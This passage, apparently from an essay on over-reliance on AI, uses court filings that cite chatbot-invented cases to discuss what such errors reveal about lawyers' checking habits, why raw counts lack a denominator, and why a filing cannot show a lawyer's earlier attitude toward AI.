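Court documents are one of the few kinds of ordinary work in which an AI's error can be both obvious and public. Some lawyers have filed documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Anyone who looked up such a case would find that it didn't exist, so such a filing is good evidence that nobody made even a simple content check. It shows that premise 4 can hold for trained professionals with a strong reason to avoid mistakes.

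A count of court filings that cite cases invented by AI doesn't show how often lawyers make this mistake. It leaves out the lawyers who found the invented cases and deleted them, as well as the false citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. It also lacks a denominator, the total number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI. Suppose that one such filing in 1,000 contains an invented case. If the number of AI-assisted filings grows from 100,000 to 500,000 a year, the number with invented cases will grow from 100 to 500, even though lawyers are as careful as before. If the number with invented cases grows only to 300, lawyers or their tools have become more reliable, even though the count has tripled.

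An invented citation also isn't evidence of what the lawyer used to think of AI. One lawyer may have refused to use chatbots for years, come to trust them after a run of good answers, and stopped looking up the cases. Another may have assumed from the first day that a chatbot works like a legal search engine. Only the first lawyer went from discounting AI advice to accepting it uncritically, but the two filings would look the same to the court. A lawyer's explanation to the judge could help distinguish them, but a lawyer facing a penalty has a reason to describe the mistake as innocent trust.
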